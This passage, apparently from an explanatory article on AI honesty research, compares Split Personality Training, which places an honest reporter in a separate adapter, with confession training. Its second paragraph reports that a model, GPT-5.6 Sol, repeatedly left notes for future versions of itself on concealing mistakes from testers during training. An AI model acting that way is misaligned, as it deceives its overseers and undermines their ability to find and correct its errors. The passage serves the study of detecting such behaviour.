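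*Split Personality Training* separates the two roles more completely by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model answers. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main model's behaviour, whereas confession training updates the weights that also produce the answers. The separation doesn't guarantee that the reporter will be honest, because the adapter still reads the main model's activations.

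In the forum discussion, the OpenAI researchers said that confessions needed more study before deployment. More recent models may provide the harder cases that the first tests lacked. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for future versions of itself on how to conceal mistakes from testers. A model that writes such notes has noticed its mistakes and tried to hide them, so asking it to confess would test the kind of failure that confessions are meant to reveal.
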